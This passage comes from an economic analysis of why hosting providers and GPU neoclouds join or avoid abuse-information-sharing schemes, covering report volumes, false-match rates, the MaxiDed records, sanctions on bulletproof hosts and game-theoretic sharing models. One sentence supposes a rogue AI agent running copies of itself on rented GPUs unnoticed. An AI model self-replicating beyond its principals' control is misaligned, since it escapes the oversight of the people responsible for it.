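Bijmans and colleagues could link only 2.6 per cent of the reports the company received to a notice sent to the client concerned. Copyright complaints made up 77 per cent of the reports and almost never led to a notice, but even without them the share was below 10 per cent. Police and industry groups had described the company as "bulletproof", meaning that it knowingly sheltered abusive customers. Bijmans and colleagues found no clear plan to enable abuse, but they did find that the company made as little effort as it could. An honest host of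 the same size would probably receive fewer reports and act on more of them.

The noise in the company's mailboxes is a problem for honest hosts too. One automated system sent the same complaint about an attack every 15 seconds, a rate of 5,760 a day. Another 57,562 reports came from Fail2Ban, a program that blocks addresses after repeated failed logins and can email a complaint about each one. In one day, 1,575 automated reports about spam led to one notice. Projects that hunt for malware also send reports. In June 2018, abuse.ch began sending automated reports to network owners from a database that had gathered more than 50,000 malware addresses in half a year (abuse.ch, 2018).

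Fairly simple automation helped the Dutch company. From 2015 it made clients who streamed copyrighted material put a complaints tool on their own sites, so that rights holders could write to them directly. The reports it received fell from almost 50,000 a month at the end of 2014 and settled at around 10,000. Later it set up a website for reports of child sexual abuse material, and 94 per cent of the reports that came through it quickly led to a notice. The Dutch government was pressing bad hosts hard at the time, so the results can't be credited to the website alone.

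These records end before language models could do much of this work. A current model can read a report written in any style, merge it with its duplicates, find the account and draft a notice to the customer. Suppose such tools cut what the small host spends on routine staff time and investigations by three-quarters, and that AI cuts the cost of the connecting software by the same proportion by writing and maintaining most of it. Membership would then cost $18,250 instead of $40,000. That is still more than the $15,000 benefit, because the costs of dues, the lawyer and wrongful suspensions remain. The people who send abuse reports can use the same tools, so the number of reports may also grow.

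### What members get back

IT-ISAC's *Return on Investment*, which is advertising for the scheme, puts the benefits of membership at more than $100,000 a year on average. It lists access to over 500 analysts, as well as daily reports that save members' own analysts hours of work. The figure seems to measure what these services are worth to a company that would otherwise need them, but a host that would never have hired an analyst doesn't save an analyst's salary by joining.

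The savings a host would notice are more modest. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a cost of €8 to €16 for each support call from an infected customer, based on interviews with internet service providers, so avoiding 200 calls a year would save €1,600 to €3,200. Avoiding a blocklist can be worth far more. The Dutch company ignored Spamhaus, which lists the sources of spam, until Spamhaus listed all of its addresses and, by the company's account, thousands of people could no longer send email. But a host can get warnings from Spamhaus without joining a scheme, because Spamhaus offers network operators a feed limited to their own addresses. Jhaveri and colleagues also describe Dutch internet providers that were often unaware of free data about infections on their networks. For a host in that position, the cheapest improvement is to start using that data.

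In *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016) tested whether such data make a difference. They studied 41 web hosts that had requested and received a list of the infected pages on their networks from StopBadware, a non-profit that fights malware. The study covered 28,548 page addresses between 2010 and 2015, and counted a page as clean once it had stayed off Google's blacklist for three weeks. Because StopBadware had not chosen the hosts at random, the researchers compared them with networks in the same country that had a similar amount of malware but had received no list.

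The lists led hosts to clean the named pages sooner and made those pages less likely to become infected again. Old infections were much harder to remove. The longer a page had been on the blacklist before the report, the longer it tended to stay there afterwards.

Receiving a list had much less effect on a host's general clean-up habits. Of 33 networks that Vasek and colleagues compared before and after they received a list, 13 improved, 3 got worse and 17 showed no clear change. Clean-up became 58 days faster in the networks that improved and 176 days slower in those that got worse. Hosts that responded quickly to the list tended to improve in the long term, which suggests that the data helped companies already inclined to use it.

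Each host in the study had asked for help, so a scheme that enrolled reluctant hosts might see weaker results. On the other hand, these hosts received a one-off list, which is less than a member would get from a continuous feed. A clean page mainly protects its visitors, and this matters more to the decision to join. Most of the benefit therefore counts toward *e*, the gain to others, and the host's own gain, *b*, may be little more than a few avoided complaints.

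The detail in a warning also affects its value. In an earlier experiment that Jhaveri and colleagues describe, researchers sent some hosts and site owners a bare notice about malware and others a notice with evidence. After 16 days, 62 per cent of the sites in the detailed group were clean, compared with 45 per cent of those that got no notice. The bare notices had no measurable effect. A scheme that accepts a bare list of addresses to save its members work may therefore pass on warnings that nobody acts on.

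### When different services see different attackers

StopBadware told hosts about problems on their own networks. Hosts in an abuse-sharing scheme also learn about attackers seen elsewhere, which is useful only if the same attackers appear on their own networks.

*The Abuse Sharing Economy*, by Thomas, Amira and colleagues, combined two weeks of abuse records from six Google services in April 2015, covering 45 million internet addresses. The services dealt with email spam, failed CAPTCHAs, fake activity on YouTube, spam comments, mass registration of fake accounts, and websites that spread malware. Each service was in effect a member of a sharing scheme that gave it the other five services' lists.

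Only 6 per cent of the addresses attacked two or more services within a day. These addresses were unusually active, though, and an average service could have blocked 14 per cent of its abusive traffic using the other services' data. Addresses that had failed the human test accounted for 43 per cent of fake account registrations, but sites that spread malware had almost nothing in common with the other forms of abuse.

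A small host that receives a hyperscaler's data should therefore expect most of it to concern attackers it will never encounter. The six services belonged to one company and still saw largely different attackers, and a small host selling one product in one country may have even less in common with a global cloud. The overlap could also be larger than 14 per cent, because Thomas and colleagues measured how often attackers happened to use the same machine against different targets. They did not follow anyone from one provider to the next, and a suspended customer who needs another server looks for a similar company.

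Members also need to act quickly on the addresses they receive. In the study, 66 per cent of abusive addresses were active on only one day, partly because internet providers keep reassigning addresses to other people. A host that reads its feed once a week would mostly be checking customers against addresses that have since passed to someone else. File hashes continue to identify the same files, so they are more useful to a company that can't react within hours.

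The volume of data would also be too much for anyone to handle by hand. The six services recorded about 8 million abusive addresses a day, while a host with 10,000 sign-ups a year has fewer than 30 a day to check. It would do better to send those few addresses to a look-up service than to maintain a copy of the list. Jhaveri and colleagues note that some blacklist maintainers already let people query the data without seeing all of it.

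### How many honest customers a warning catches

Thomas and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic. Some addresses are shared by several users, and some belong to infected computers that their owners still use. Because most customers are honest, wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false matches.

Suppose the small host checks 10,000 customers in a year and 1 per cent of them, or 100, are misusing its servers. The scheme's indicators match 80 per cent of the abusive customers, and also 2 per cent of the honest ones. The host gets 80 correct matches and 198 false ones, so only 29 per cent of the people it investigates have done anything wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of customers who are abusive, *s* the share of those whom the indicators match, and *f* the share of honest customers matched by mistake, the share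 of matches that are correct is:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table applies this formula to other invented rates, keeping *s* at 80 per cent.

| Abusive customers | Honest customers matched by mistake | Correct matches | False matches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 8 | 10 | 44% |

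A careful host with few abusive customers gets the worst ratio of false matches to correct ones, because it has just as many honest customers who could be matched by mistake but hardly any abusive ones to catch. It also has the least to gain from joining.

An error rate of 0.1 per cent is possible. Google (2012) reported this rate for a system that judged whether logins were suspicious. The system handled at least 60,000 logins a second, so even at that rate it would have flagged around 60 honest ones every second. But Google was using its own detailed records. Thomas and colleagues estimated that a service that blocked every address on another service's list would have turned away 6 to 16 per cent of legitimate new users. They call these upper bounds, since some of the apparently honest traffic may have been undetected abuse. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the small host would have 990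 false matches and 80 correct ones.

In the first case, investigating 278 matches for 20 minutes each takes about 93 hours a year. At $65 an hour, this comes to the $6,000 in the cost table. If the analyst still misjudges one in 20 of the honest customers, the host suspends about ten of them. At $200 each for refunds, apologies and lost business, those mistakes cost the other $2,000. Suspending everyone who matched without investigating would save $6,000, but the host would lose almost $40,000 on 198 honest customers, as much as the whole membership costs.

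Hosts sometimes act on bad information. In one test that Jhaveri and colleagues describe, researchers sent false abuse reports to 22 hosting companies, and three suspended the reported account or warned its owner that it was compromised.

A host can reduce false matches by investigating only customers who match on both a payment card and a login address. If the errors in the two are unrelated, the number of false matches falls from 198 to about four, and the number of abusive customers caught falls from 80 to 64. This is probably worthwhile for a company with one part-time analyst, but it depends on the scheme sharing both indicators for the same customer. The errors may also be related, for example when a thief uses an honest person's card and computer.

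### What may not apply to GPU rental

Most of this evidence comes from web hosting or consumer services. Vasek and colleagues studied infected web pages, and a customer who rents GPUs to train a model may not have any web pages. Copyright complaints, which made up most of the Dutch company's mail, should be rare at neoclouds for the same reason. The addresses in the Google study were attacking email and video services, so their low overlap is weak evidence of how many neoclouds one fraudulent customer will try.

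A neocloud may also receive far fewer abuse reports than a web host without having less abuse. Spam and network attacks reach outsiders, who complain. But someone who uses stolen credentials to run a model on rented GPUs may disturb nobody outside the data centre, and the same is true of a rogue AI agent running copies of itself. Warnings from other providers could therefore be more useful to a neocloud than to a web host, because it has fewer other ways of finding out about abuse.

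The same calculation of false matches applies to any provider, but the consequences of acting on one differ. A small neocloud with 200 customers and the same rates as in the first case would have two abusive customers and about four false matches a year. That is few enough for someone to phone each customer before taking action. The calls are worth making because a customer spending $20,000 a month on a training run will not accept $200 in compensation for losing it.

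## Fear of losing customers

A provider can lose customers in ways other than mistaken suspensions. Some customers misuse its machines but pay their bills, and the provider has to drop them once it is warned about them. Some honest customers give up when signing up involves an identity check or a wait. Others would pass any check but don't want their details in a pool that other companies can read.

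Joining a scheme makes some of these losses more likely than others. A provider can compare a new customer's card and login address with the scheme's indicators in the background, and an honest customer notices nothing unless they are wrongly matched. Identity checks at sign-up are a separate decision. A provider that joins without changing its sign-up page mainly risks losing the money it earns from abusive customers.

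Customers who object to sharing are hard to count, because few people explain why they chose another host. A company training a secret model may worry about what outsiders could learn, and a dissident may be hiding from a government. Their risk depends on the scheme's design. If members download the indicators and do the matching themselves, an honest customer's details never leave the host. If the host sends every new address to a look-up service, the service's operator can see everyone who signs up. This is a problem for small hosts, because a look-up service would otherwise suit them better.

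### What companies ask of a new customer

The table compares four GPU rental companies with two hyperscalers. The details come from Clore.ai's *FAQ*, Vast.ai's *Launch Your First GPU in Minutes*, Hyperbolic's getting-started guide, Runpod's *Billing overview*, AWS's account instructions and *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, and Google Cloud's quota rules.

| Company | Steps for a new customer | Money and limits at the start |
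|---|---|---|
| Clore.ai | Email address and password | Deposit in cryptocurrency, no strict minimum |
| Vast.ai | Email address | $5, by card or cryptocurrency |
| Hyperbolic | Email address or Google account, details of organisation | $10 by card |
| Runpod | Card, or cryptocurrency after any required identity check | $10, and spending of up to $80 an hour |
| AWS | Contact details, payment method, billing address, code sent to a phone | Up to 24 hours' wait; no GPUs until the customer asks for a higher limit |
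| Google Cloud | Billing account | Limits that vary by project and may rise with use |

The AWS limit of zero comes from the company's separate European cloud, and covers both of its main families of GPU machines.

Hyperscalers don't learn much more than smaller providers do about who a new customer is. AWS checks only that the customer controls a phone number and has a means of payment, apart from extra verification for some accounts in India. The providers differ more in how much a new customer can rent on the first day. Runpod's spending limit allows 32 GPUs at once at $2.50 an hour each, while a new AWS customer has to ask before renting any.

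Some companies advertise a lack of obstacles. Vast.ai quotes a customer who couldn't get more than two GPUs from AWS but can start 48 or 64 on its marketplace, "no questions asked". Vast.ai evidently expects this to win business, though a testimonial in an advertisement doesn't show how many customers care about it.

GPU limits turn away some customers who seem honest. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer with active billing wanted to spend $35 to $140 a month on a single GPU to train a Korean speech model. The customer's limit was zero, and Google's system automatically rejected a request to raise it. A reply in another thread, *Can't create instances with GPUs*, quotes terms that bar free-trial users from using GPUs. Such refusals may not be about fraud, because limits also ration scarce chips. Google can easily do without $140 a month, but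 a new GPU company might depend on such customers.

General hosting companies often rely on payment to verify customers. According to Vultr's *Why do I need to enter a payment method?*, a valid payment method verifies the customer's identity and protects the company from automated abuse, fraud and spam. DigitalOcean's *Payment Methods* gives much the same reason, and Akamai's *Get started* asks for a phone number. But Vultr also accepts cryptocurrency, which on its own reveals little about the person paying.

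Prepayment in cryptocurrency also weakens a provider's incentive to check its customers. No bank can reverse the payment, so the provider keeps the money whatever the customer does with the machine. This protects the provider against fraud but does not protect the victims of its customers. Cryptocurrency payments leave no card fingerprint for other companies to match.

### Why an empty GPU is expensive

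Suppose a neocloud owns 1,000 GPUs, charges $2.50 an hour for each and rents out 80 per cent of the available hours. In a year it earns:

1,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 × $2.50 = $17.5 million

If joining a scheme and tightening sign-up cost the small host 2 per cent of its sales, it would lose about $350,000, almost nine times its total membership bill of $40,000. A loss of that size could easily happen if a fifth of its revenue came from new customers who sign up online and the tighter checks put off a tenth of them.

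Nearly all of the $350,000 would come out of profit, because the company has to repay the loan on its chips and pay for its building and staff whether or not anyone rents, and it can't save an unsold hour to sell later. Suppose its costs are $15.5 million, leaving a profit of $2 million, and each unrented hour saves it only 15 cents in electricity and card fees. Losing 2 per cent of sales would then reduce its profit by about $330,000, or 16 per cent. The company has to rent out about 70 per cent of its hours to break even, so it can't lose many sales before it makes a loss.

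Web hosts have fixed costs too, but hundreds of customers can share an ordinary server, which is far cheaper than a GPU server. Neoclouds often buy their chips with borrowed money. In July 2026, Nebius raised about $775 million in debt backed by its installed GPUs and contracted customer payments, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Stricter checks on strangers don't threaten such payments, but a small neocloud without long contracts has to repay its lenders from hourly rentals, including those to strangers.

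### When someone else wants the chips

The $350,000 loss assumes that nobody else rents the chips the company withholds from the customers it loses. If other customers take a share *r* of those hours at the same price, the loss in sales falls to:

$350,000 × (1 − *r*)

With 90 per cent of the hours rented again, the company loses $35,000.

An occupancy of 80 per cent can go with very different values of *r*. If a fifth of the chips stand idle all year, the chip a refused customer would have rented also stands idle, and the company loses the whole sale. If the company is instead full for 60 per cent of the year and half empty for the rest, occupancy still averages 80 per cent, but three-quarters of the rented hours fall in the full periods, when another customer is waiting. If the lost sales are spread evenly over the rented hours, the loss then falls to about $88,000.

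Rental prices suggest that many neoclouds had rented out most of their chips in the autumn of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an October finding by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that rents had risen since January by 160 per cent for Nvidia's H200 chip, 120 per cent for the newer B200 and 35 per cent for the older H100. iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) gives figures from the data company Silicon Data that show H100 rents rising from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August. Prices are only indirect evidence of occupancy, but companies with many idle chips seldom raise prices this fast.

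When prices rise, an idle hour also loses more revenue. Asianet Newsable reports that Nebius raised its hourly price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1. At $4.50, the example company's 1,000 GPUs would earn $31.5 million, and losing 2 per cent of sales would cost it about $630,000. But it would lose less than the original $350,000 if it could re-rent at least 45 per cent of the freed hours.

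The shortage may not last. In the first quarter of 2026, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23 per cent below their January level before they recovered, according to iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). A full year of rents that low would cost the company in the example $4 million and turn its $2 million profit into a $2 million loss. It would then be much harder to persuade the company to turn customers away. A scheme has a better chance of recruiting neoclouds while chips are scarce, and should ask them to commit for longer than a year.

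### Customers who cost more than they pay

Hosts lose money on some abusive customers, so they have a good reason to want them gone. Suppose someone uses a stolen card to rent 800 GPU-hours at $2.50, and the cardholder complains. The bank reverses the $2,000 payment (a chargeback) and charges the host a $20 fee. The host has also used $64 of electricity and two hours of an employee's time, worth $130. It is a little over $200 worse off if the chips would otherwise have been idle, but about $2,100 worse off if an honest customer would have rented them.

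When chips are scarce, a company therefore has more reason to check its customers, because it loses less by turning someone away and more by letting a fraudster in.

The result is different if the same person pays $2,000 in cryptocurrency and attacks people elsewhere. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the company makes over $1,900 after paying for electricity. If each abuse report takes two minutes of staff time, it would take almost 900 reports to use up that profit. The company might not receive any, because GPU customers may not disturb anyone who would complain.

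A small web host has much thinner margins. If it makes a $10 monthly profit on a $35 server, handling five complaints at two minutes each costs more than that profit. One spammer can also get the host's IP addresses onto a blocklist, which drives honest customers away. Blocklisting matters less to customers who are training models, so a neocloud has less pressure to keep its addresses off blocklists.

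Hosts rarely publish what an abusive customer costs them, but their payment rules give some idea of the losses they expect. Vultr and DigitalOcean require a payment method partly to keep out abuse, even though this adds a step for everyone else. Runpod tells customers with prepaid cards to deposit at least $100 at a time, ten times its usual starting amount, presumably because such cards carry more risk. These companies will inconvenience customers somewhat when their own money is at risk, but their rules don't show that they would do as much to protect other people.

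### MaxiDed and the price of tolerance

Some hosts openly sell tolerance of abuse, so sharing abuse information threatens their main business. If abusive customers were very profitable, we would expect these hosts to make large profits.

MaxiDed was one of the largest sellers of hosting that tolerated abuse until Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed the seized records, which went back to 2011. MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers from ordinary hosting companies, usually listing the kinds of abuse each server allowed. It had no network of its own, but it handled the customers and their payments and kept 20 per cent of each merchant's sales.

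Customers paid surprisingly little extra for hosting that allowed abuse. The median price of a virtual server was $25 a month without permission for abuse and $35 with it. For a whole physical machine, the median rose from $95 to $146. Only the riskiest packages cost much more. The median was $174 for packages that let customers fake the source of their traffic, a common technique for flooding a target, compared with $50 for all packages that didn't allow abuse.

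The company took in about $3.4 million over the whole period and made about $280,000 before it paid for staff, offices or equipment.

| Year | Revenue | Payments to merchants and hosts | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $80,000 | $1,000 | $79,000 |
| 2012 | $345,000 | $72,000 | $273,000 |
| 2013 | $458,000 | $180,000 | $278,000 |
| 2014 | $420,000 | $329,000 | $91,000 |
| 2015 | $615,000 | $571,000 | $44,000 |
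| 2016 | $733,000 | $726,000 | $7,000 |
| 2017 | $566,000 | $873,000 | −$306,000 |
| 2018 (to May) | $178,000 | $363,000 | −$185,000 |

Even the early profit figures may be too high. Paying suppliers about $1,000 to earn $80,000 is hard to believe, and the payment records for 2011 have a gap of more than four months.

The later losses need a different explanation. MaxiDed's owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that distributed child sexual abuse material, among other things. DepFile used MaxiDed's servers and left about $399,000 in bills unpaid. If it had paid, MaxiDed would have made almost $680,000, still modest for more than seven years' work. DepFile made about $4.4 million. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that the owners may have valued MaxiDed more as a source of cheap servers than as a business.

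Demand was also weak. Merchants listed 14,931 packages that allowed abuse, but only about a fifth ever sold. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that customers were scarcer than servers, and that competition between merchants probably kept prices down.

The records are also relevant to honest hosts, because the servers came from 394 legitimate providers. These providers earned their normal price and had to deal with the complaints, while the merchants and MaxiDed kept the premium that customers paid for permission to misuse the machines. On average, each provider received a little over 20 of the orders that allowed abuse in the whole period, so most would have lost little business without them, though the 15 that hosted half of these servers had more to lose.

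The MaxiDed case counts against the common belief that hosting abusive customers is lucrative. But MaxiDed is only one company, and it closed before GPU rental became a large business. A customer who needs expensive chips might pay more for a host that tolerates abuse than someone who needs a $35 server would.

### Sanctions and seizures

Noroozian and colleagues thought such thin margins would make hosts vulnerable to anything that raised their costs, including a plausible threat of prosecution. Governments have put much more pressure on these hosts since 2025.

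The United States sanctioned the Russian host Aeza Group on July 1, 2025 (Intel 471, *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge*, 2026). That November, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another Russian host, whose customers included the ransomware group LockBit, according to the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*. Baker McKenzie's *US, UK and Australia Jointly Sanction Russian Cybercrime Service Providers* reports that the United States and Britain also sanctioned Hypercore, which they identified as a front for Aeza. The European Union sanctioned Media Land in July 2026.

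Police have also targeted the businesses directly. In October 2026, the US Department of Justice announced the seizure of Virtualine's web domain (*"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation*, 2026). *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments to bulletproof hosts that researchers had tracked that year. Dutch police took dozens of its servers and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers (Cybernews, *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*).

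In March 2026, Virtualine began selling an "additional protection plan" to customers who feared the police, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). Virtualine promised that if police sent an official request about a customer's server, it would move the server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on. A host like this won't join a scheme in good faith, because its income depends on the customers that the warnings would be about.

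When one of these hosts is closed or weakened, its customers may move to another provider. Intel 471 followed 2,240 web domains that had used a service run by Media Land's owner, who disappeared from criminal forums in late April 2026. By June, 1,439 were still active, and about 80 per cent of those still used the owner's known infrastructure. Of those that had moved, 84 went to Cloudflare, the most common destination, and others went to Amazon, Akamai and DigitalOcean. Displaced customers therefore don't always look for the most careless small host, although some of these domains may have used Cloudflare only as a front for servers elsewhere.

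Sanctions can make a paying customer a legal risk for an honest host. In 2026, the US government sanctioned First VPN Service, which sold ransomware groups a way to hide their location, and its administrator. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* says the administrator had used false names to buy infrastructure from companies that might otherwise have refused because of past complaints. Under US law, a company can be penalized for dealing with a sanctioned party even if it didn't know who the customer was. A warning from another provider can save a host from that risk, so joining a sharing scheme benefits the host as well as others.

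### Which providers have reason to worry

A neocloud that relies on long contracts has little reason to fear losing customers by joining a scheme, because it already knows its main customers, and large customers tend to ask for more security. A smaller neocloud whose chips are all rented can also afford to turn customers away, at least while rents are high and others are waiting.

Small web hosts often worry more than they need to about losing customers. Their worst customers bring chargebacks, complaints and blocked addresses, and pay too little to make up for them. Hosts have more reason to worry about losing honest customers, but background matching needn't add any steps for those customers. A host that also demands identity documents may well lose sales if its competitors don't. It would lose fewer if every competitor had to ask for the same documents.

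GPU marketplaces have more to lose because easy access is part of what they sell. A marketplace that adds checks can lose suppliers as well as customers. When it turns a customer away, it loses only its commission, but the machine's owner loses the rest of the price and may list the machine elsewhere.

The fear of losing customers is most justified at a small neocloud that has idle chips, debts to repay and many customers who prepay in cryptocurrency. Suppose such a company rents out 100 GPUs half the time at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Its sales are about $1.1 million a year, and 5 per cent of that comes from abusive customers who pay reliably. If it joined a scheme and suspended all the abusive customers, it would lose about $51,000 in profit on top of the $40,000 cost of membership.

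## Fear of revealing business information to competitors

Some members of a scheme compete for the same customers. A provider that reports misuse also reveals something about its business to these competitors, who may be able to use it against the provider.

### What a report can reveal

Customers' names are the most sensitive item. A report normally concerns someone the provider has just suspended, whom few competitors would want, but it can also involve an honest customer. If an intruder uses a key that a large client left exposed, the provider's report describes activity in that client's account. A mistaken report also identifies an honest customer, and the operator of a shared look-up service may see every sign-up.

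Reports can also show how much customers rent. If a report shows that a new customer started forty servers within an hour, a rival can tell that the provider had forty servers free. The daily number of look-ups shows how fast the provider is growing.

Competitors could infer from the number of reports how often customers misuse a provider's machines. This is a poor measure, because a provider that looks harder finds more misuse, but a rival's salespeople could cite the number without explaining that. The details of a break-in can show where a provider's defences are weak. If a report gives the times when the misuse began and when someone noticed it, readers can work out how slow the provider was.

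These risks grow when a few customers supply most of the revenue. Suppose one AI developer pays a neocloud $5.25 million a year, 30 per cent of its $17.5 million revenue. If sharing makes a competitor one percentage point more likely to win that developer, the neocloud loses $52,500 a year in expected revenue, more than the $40,000 that membership cost the small host. For a web host whose customers each pay $100 a year, the same increase in the risk of losing one customer costs $1 a year.

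A competitor can use shared abuse information to win a customer only if it can serve that customer. A five-person web host can't take a large training job from a neocloud, but a hyperscaler can. Hyperscalers also rent chips from neoclouds, so a hyperscaler that learned of a neocloud's break-ins could use them to argue for a lower price.

### Why competitors might still share

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, modeled two firms and found that they share more as their products become more alike, although one might expect close competitors to share least.

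The firms first decide how much to spend on security, *t*, and what fraction of their security information to share, *s*, from 0 to 1. Then they set their prices, *p*. Firm 1's sales are:

*q*₁ = *a* − *b*₁*p*₁ + *b*₂*p*₂ + *B*₁

Here *a* is the basic level of demand, *b*₁ measures how many sales a firm loses when it raises its own price, and *b*₂ how many it gains when its rival does. If *b*₂ is zero, the firms don't compete at all. If it equals *b*₁, customers see no difference between their products. The last term is the effect of security on sales:

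*B*₁ = *t*₁ − *θt*₂ + *d* · *t*₂*s*₂ − *g*₁

A firm's own spending on security attracts customers, and its rival's spending draws some of them away (*θ* is less than 1). The third part is the benefit of the information the rival shares, which reassures the firm's customers. The last part, *g*₁, is the leakage cost, the sales a firm loses because news of its breaches may get out. This cost rises at an increasing rate as the firm shares more. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that information from a rival makes a firm's own security cheaper.

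In this model, a firm that shares helps its rival directly and itself only indirectly. The rival's product becomes more attractive, so the rival raises its price, and the firm can then charge more without losing as many customers. The closer the two products are, the more the firm gains from the rival's higher price. With a simple leakage cost of *φs*² and fixed spending on security, the equations give the best amount to share as:

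*s* = (*b*₂ / *b*₁) × *dt* / 4*φ*

Suppose *dt* is 1 and *φ* is 0.5. A firm then shares 10 per cent of its information if *b*₂ is a fifth of *b*₁, and 40 per cent if *b*₂ is four-fifths of *b*₁. If leaks do twice as much damage, the firm shares 20 per cent in the second case instead of 40.

Gal-Or and Ghose also find that sharing and security spending reinforce each other, as long as a firm's spending doesn't take too many customers from its rival. When one firm spends or shares more, the other does more of both. Gordon and colleagues, using a model where firms have no customers to attract, find that firms spend less on security when they share information.

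The result about competition is only partly reassuring for small hosts. The model links sharing to similar products, but according to a footnote, the benefit of sharing falls as the number of firms rises, and hosting has both similar products and many firms. Larger firms also share more in the model, because the benefits apply to more sales.

Two assumptions fit hosting badly. The first is that a firm gains more from its first small amount of sharing than it loses through leaks, which guarantees that some sharing takes place. A neocloud whose first report would concern its largest client might lose more than it gained. The second is that customers notice the sharing and find it reassuring. Few people who rent a server know which schemes the host belongs to, and if *d* is zero in the formula, no firm shares anything.

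Gal-Or and Ghose also consider security costs that grow with a firm's sales. In that case, shared information lowers a rival's cost per sale and lets it cut prices, so firms have less reason to share. This case is closer to abuse handling, because a host with more customers has more matches to investigate.

### Hausken's models

The economist Kjell Hausken's models focus on attackers. In *Information sharing among firms and cyber attacks* (2007), he finds that two firms share more information and spend more on security when an attack on one is more likely to reach the other. As attacks grow heavier, both sharing and spending first rise and then fall. He also finds that firms free-ride on each other when left to themselves.

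A later model, in *Security Investment, Hacking, and Information Sharing between Firms and between Hackers* (2017), has two firms and two hackers. The firms can share what they learn from the first hacker's attack before the second hacker attacks. The information a firm receives counts as part of its defence, so the firm can spend less of its own money. The article contrasts this substitution of information for spending, which Hausken had found before, with Gal-Or and Ghose's result that spending and sharing rise together.

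| Change | Sharing in Gal-Or and Ghose | Sharing in Hausken |
|---|---|---|
| The firms' products become more alike | Rises | Not modelled |
| Attacks spread more easily between the firms | Not modelled | Rises |
| Security becomes cheaper | Rises | Falls |
| Leaks do more damage | Falls | Falls |

Giving small hosts free tools would make security cheaper for them, which would partly replace sharing in Hausken's models but encourage it in Gal-Or and Ghose's. For abuse data, encouragement seems more likely, though for a simpler reason than Gal-Or and Ghose's: a host without monitoring has hardly anything to report.

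Theory alone won't show how much competitors fear one another. In *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, Laube and Böhme reviewed theoretical models of information sharing and found that many assume sharing is beneficial, often without any test against real data.

### What firms say and what they do

In *Incentives and Challenges for Information Sharing* (2010), ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, asked security professionals to rank 15 barriers to sharing. They ranked poor-quality information first, damage to reputation second, fear of leaks sixth and habits of rivalry eleventh. The loss of a competitive edge was part of the barrier ranked fourteenth. They seem to have worried much more about appearing to have weak security than about helping a rival.

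They did object to salespeople attending the meetings. One interviewee described a "gentlemen's agreement" that members would not use the information commercially. So the low ranking may partly reflect rules that already kept commercial staff out.

Only a few experts took part, and ENISA cautions that the results may not apply to other countries or industries. The group probably didn't include anyone from firms that avoided every scheme for fear of revealing information to competitors. ENISA also looked for earlier research and found only four empirical studies of such exchanges, none rigorous enough to show why firms did or didn't share.

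A larger survey, *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), leaves the same gap. It received answers from 262 of the 424 members of a Swiss information-sharing centre for critical infrastructure. Members who found sharing laborious reported sharing less, and those who expected help in return reported sharing more. Hoping for a better reputation within the group made no measurable difference.

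One survey statement, that colleagues would not take advantage of the knowledge a member shared, came close to addressing the fear of competitors. Mermoud and colleagues left it out of their analysis because the answers fitted poorly with those to the other trust questions, so their results can't show whether this fear reduces sharing. The survey also covered only members, which excluded anyone the fear had kept from joining.

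Banks hire competing companies to take down phishing sites, which are fake websites that steal people's passwords. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton studied six months of these companies' data and presented the results in 2008. The companies expected to remove a site within hours, but the average site lasted days. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* attributes part of the difference to the companies' failure to share their lists of sites with one another.

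Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* reports that Moore compared two companies' lists of web pages imitating banks. Each company had roughly 50 to 100 banks as clients. More than a third of the pages imitating a bank were unknown to the company the bank had hired. Sites that the company learned of later than someone else survived two days longer on average, according to a Clayton post quoted by CircleID (2008). Shostack + Friends Blog (2008) quotes the researchers' rough estimate that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk.

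Moore and Clayton proposed that take-down companies exchange their raw lists of sites, so that each could pick out those aimed at its own clients, but Moore could not persuade the companies to do so. Rivalry alone can't explain the refusal, because antivirus companies also compete and yet share. Hosts may be easier to persuade, because a list of suspended customers is not a large part of what a host sells, as the list of sites presumably is for a take-down company.

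The phishing study measures the harm from not sharing information but does not isolate the reason for withholding it. The reason is clearer in a case described by Gal-Or and Ghose. In January 2003, a security company called NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems, of passing information about software flaws to outsiders. NGSS believed some of these outsiders were potential competitors, and it cut its ties with CERT.

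AI developers have tried to prevent such disputes with rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear a competitive disadvantage, but it does not measure this effect. Under the forum's agreement, members may use what they receive only for listed purposes, such as detecting threats and improving safeguards. Six competitors have accepted these terms. A small host would find it harder to rely on them because it would struggle to prove that a larger member's sales team had seen a report, and even with proof, it might not be able to afford a lawsuit.

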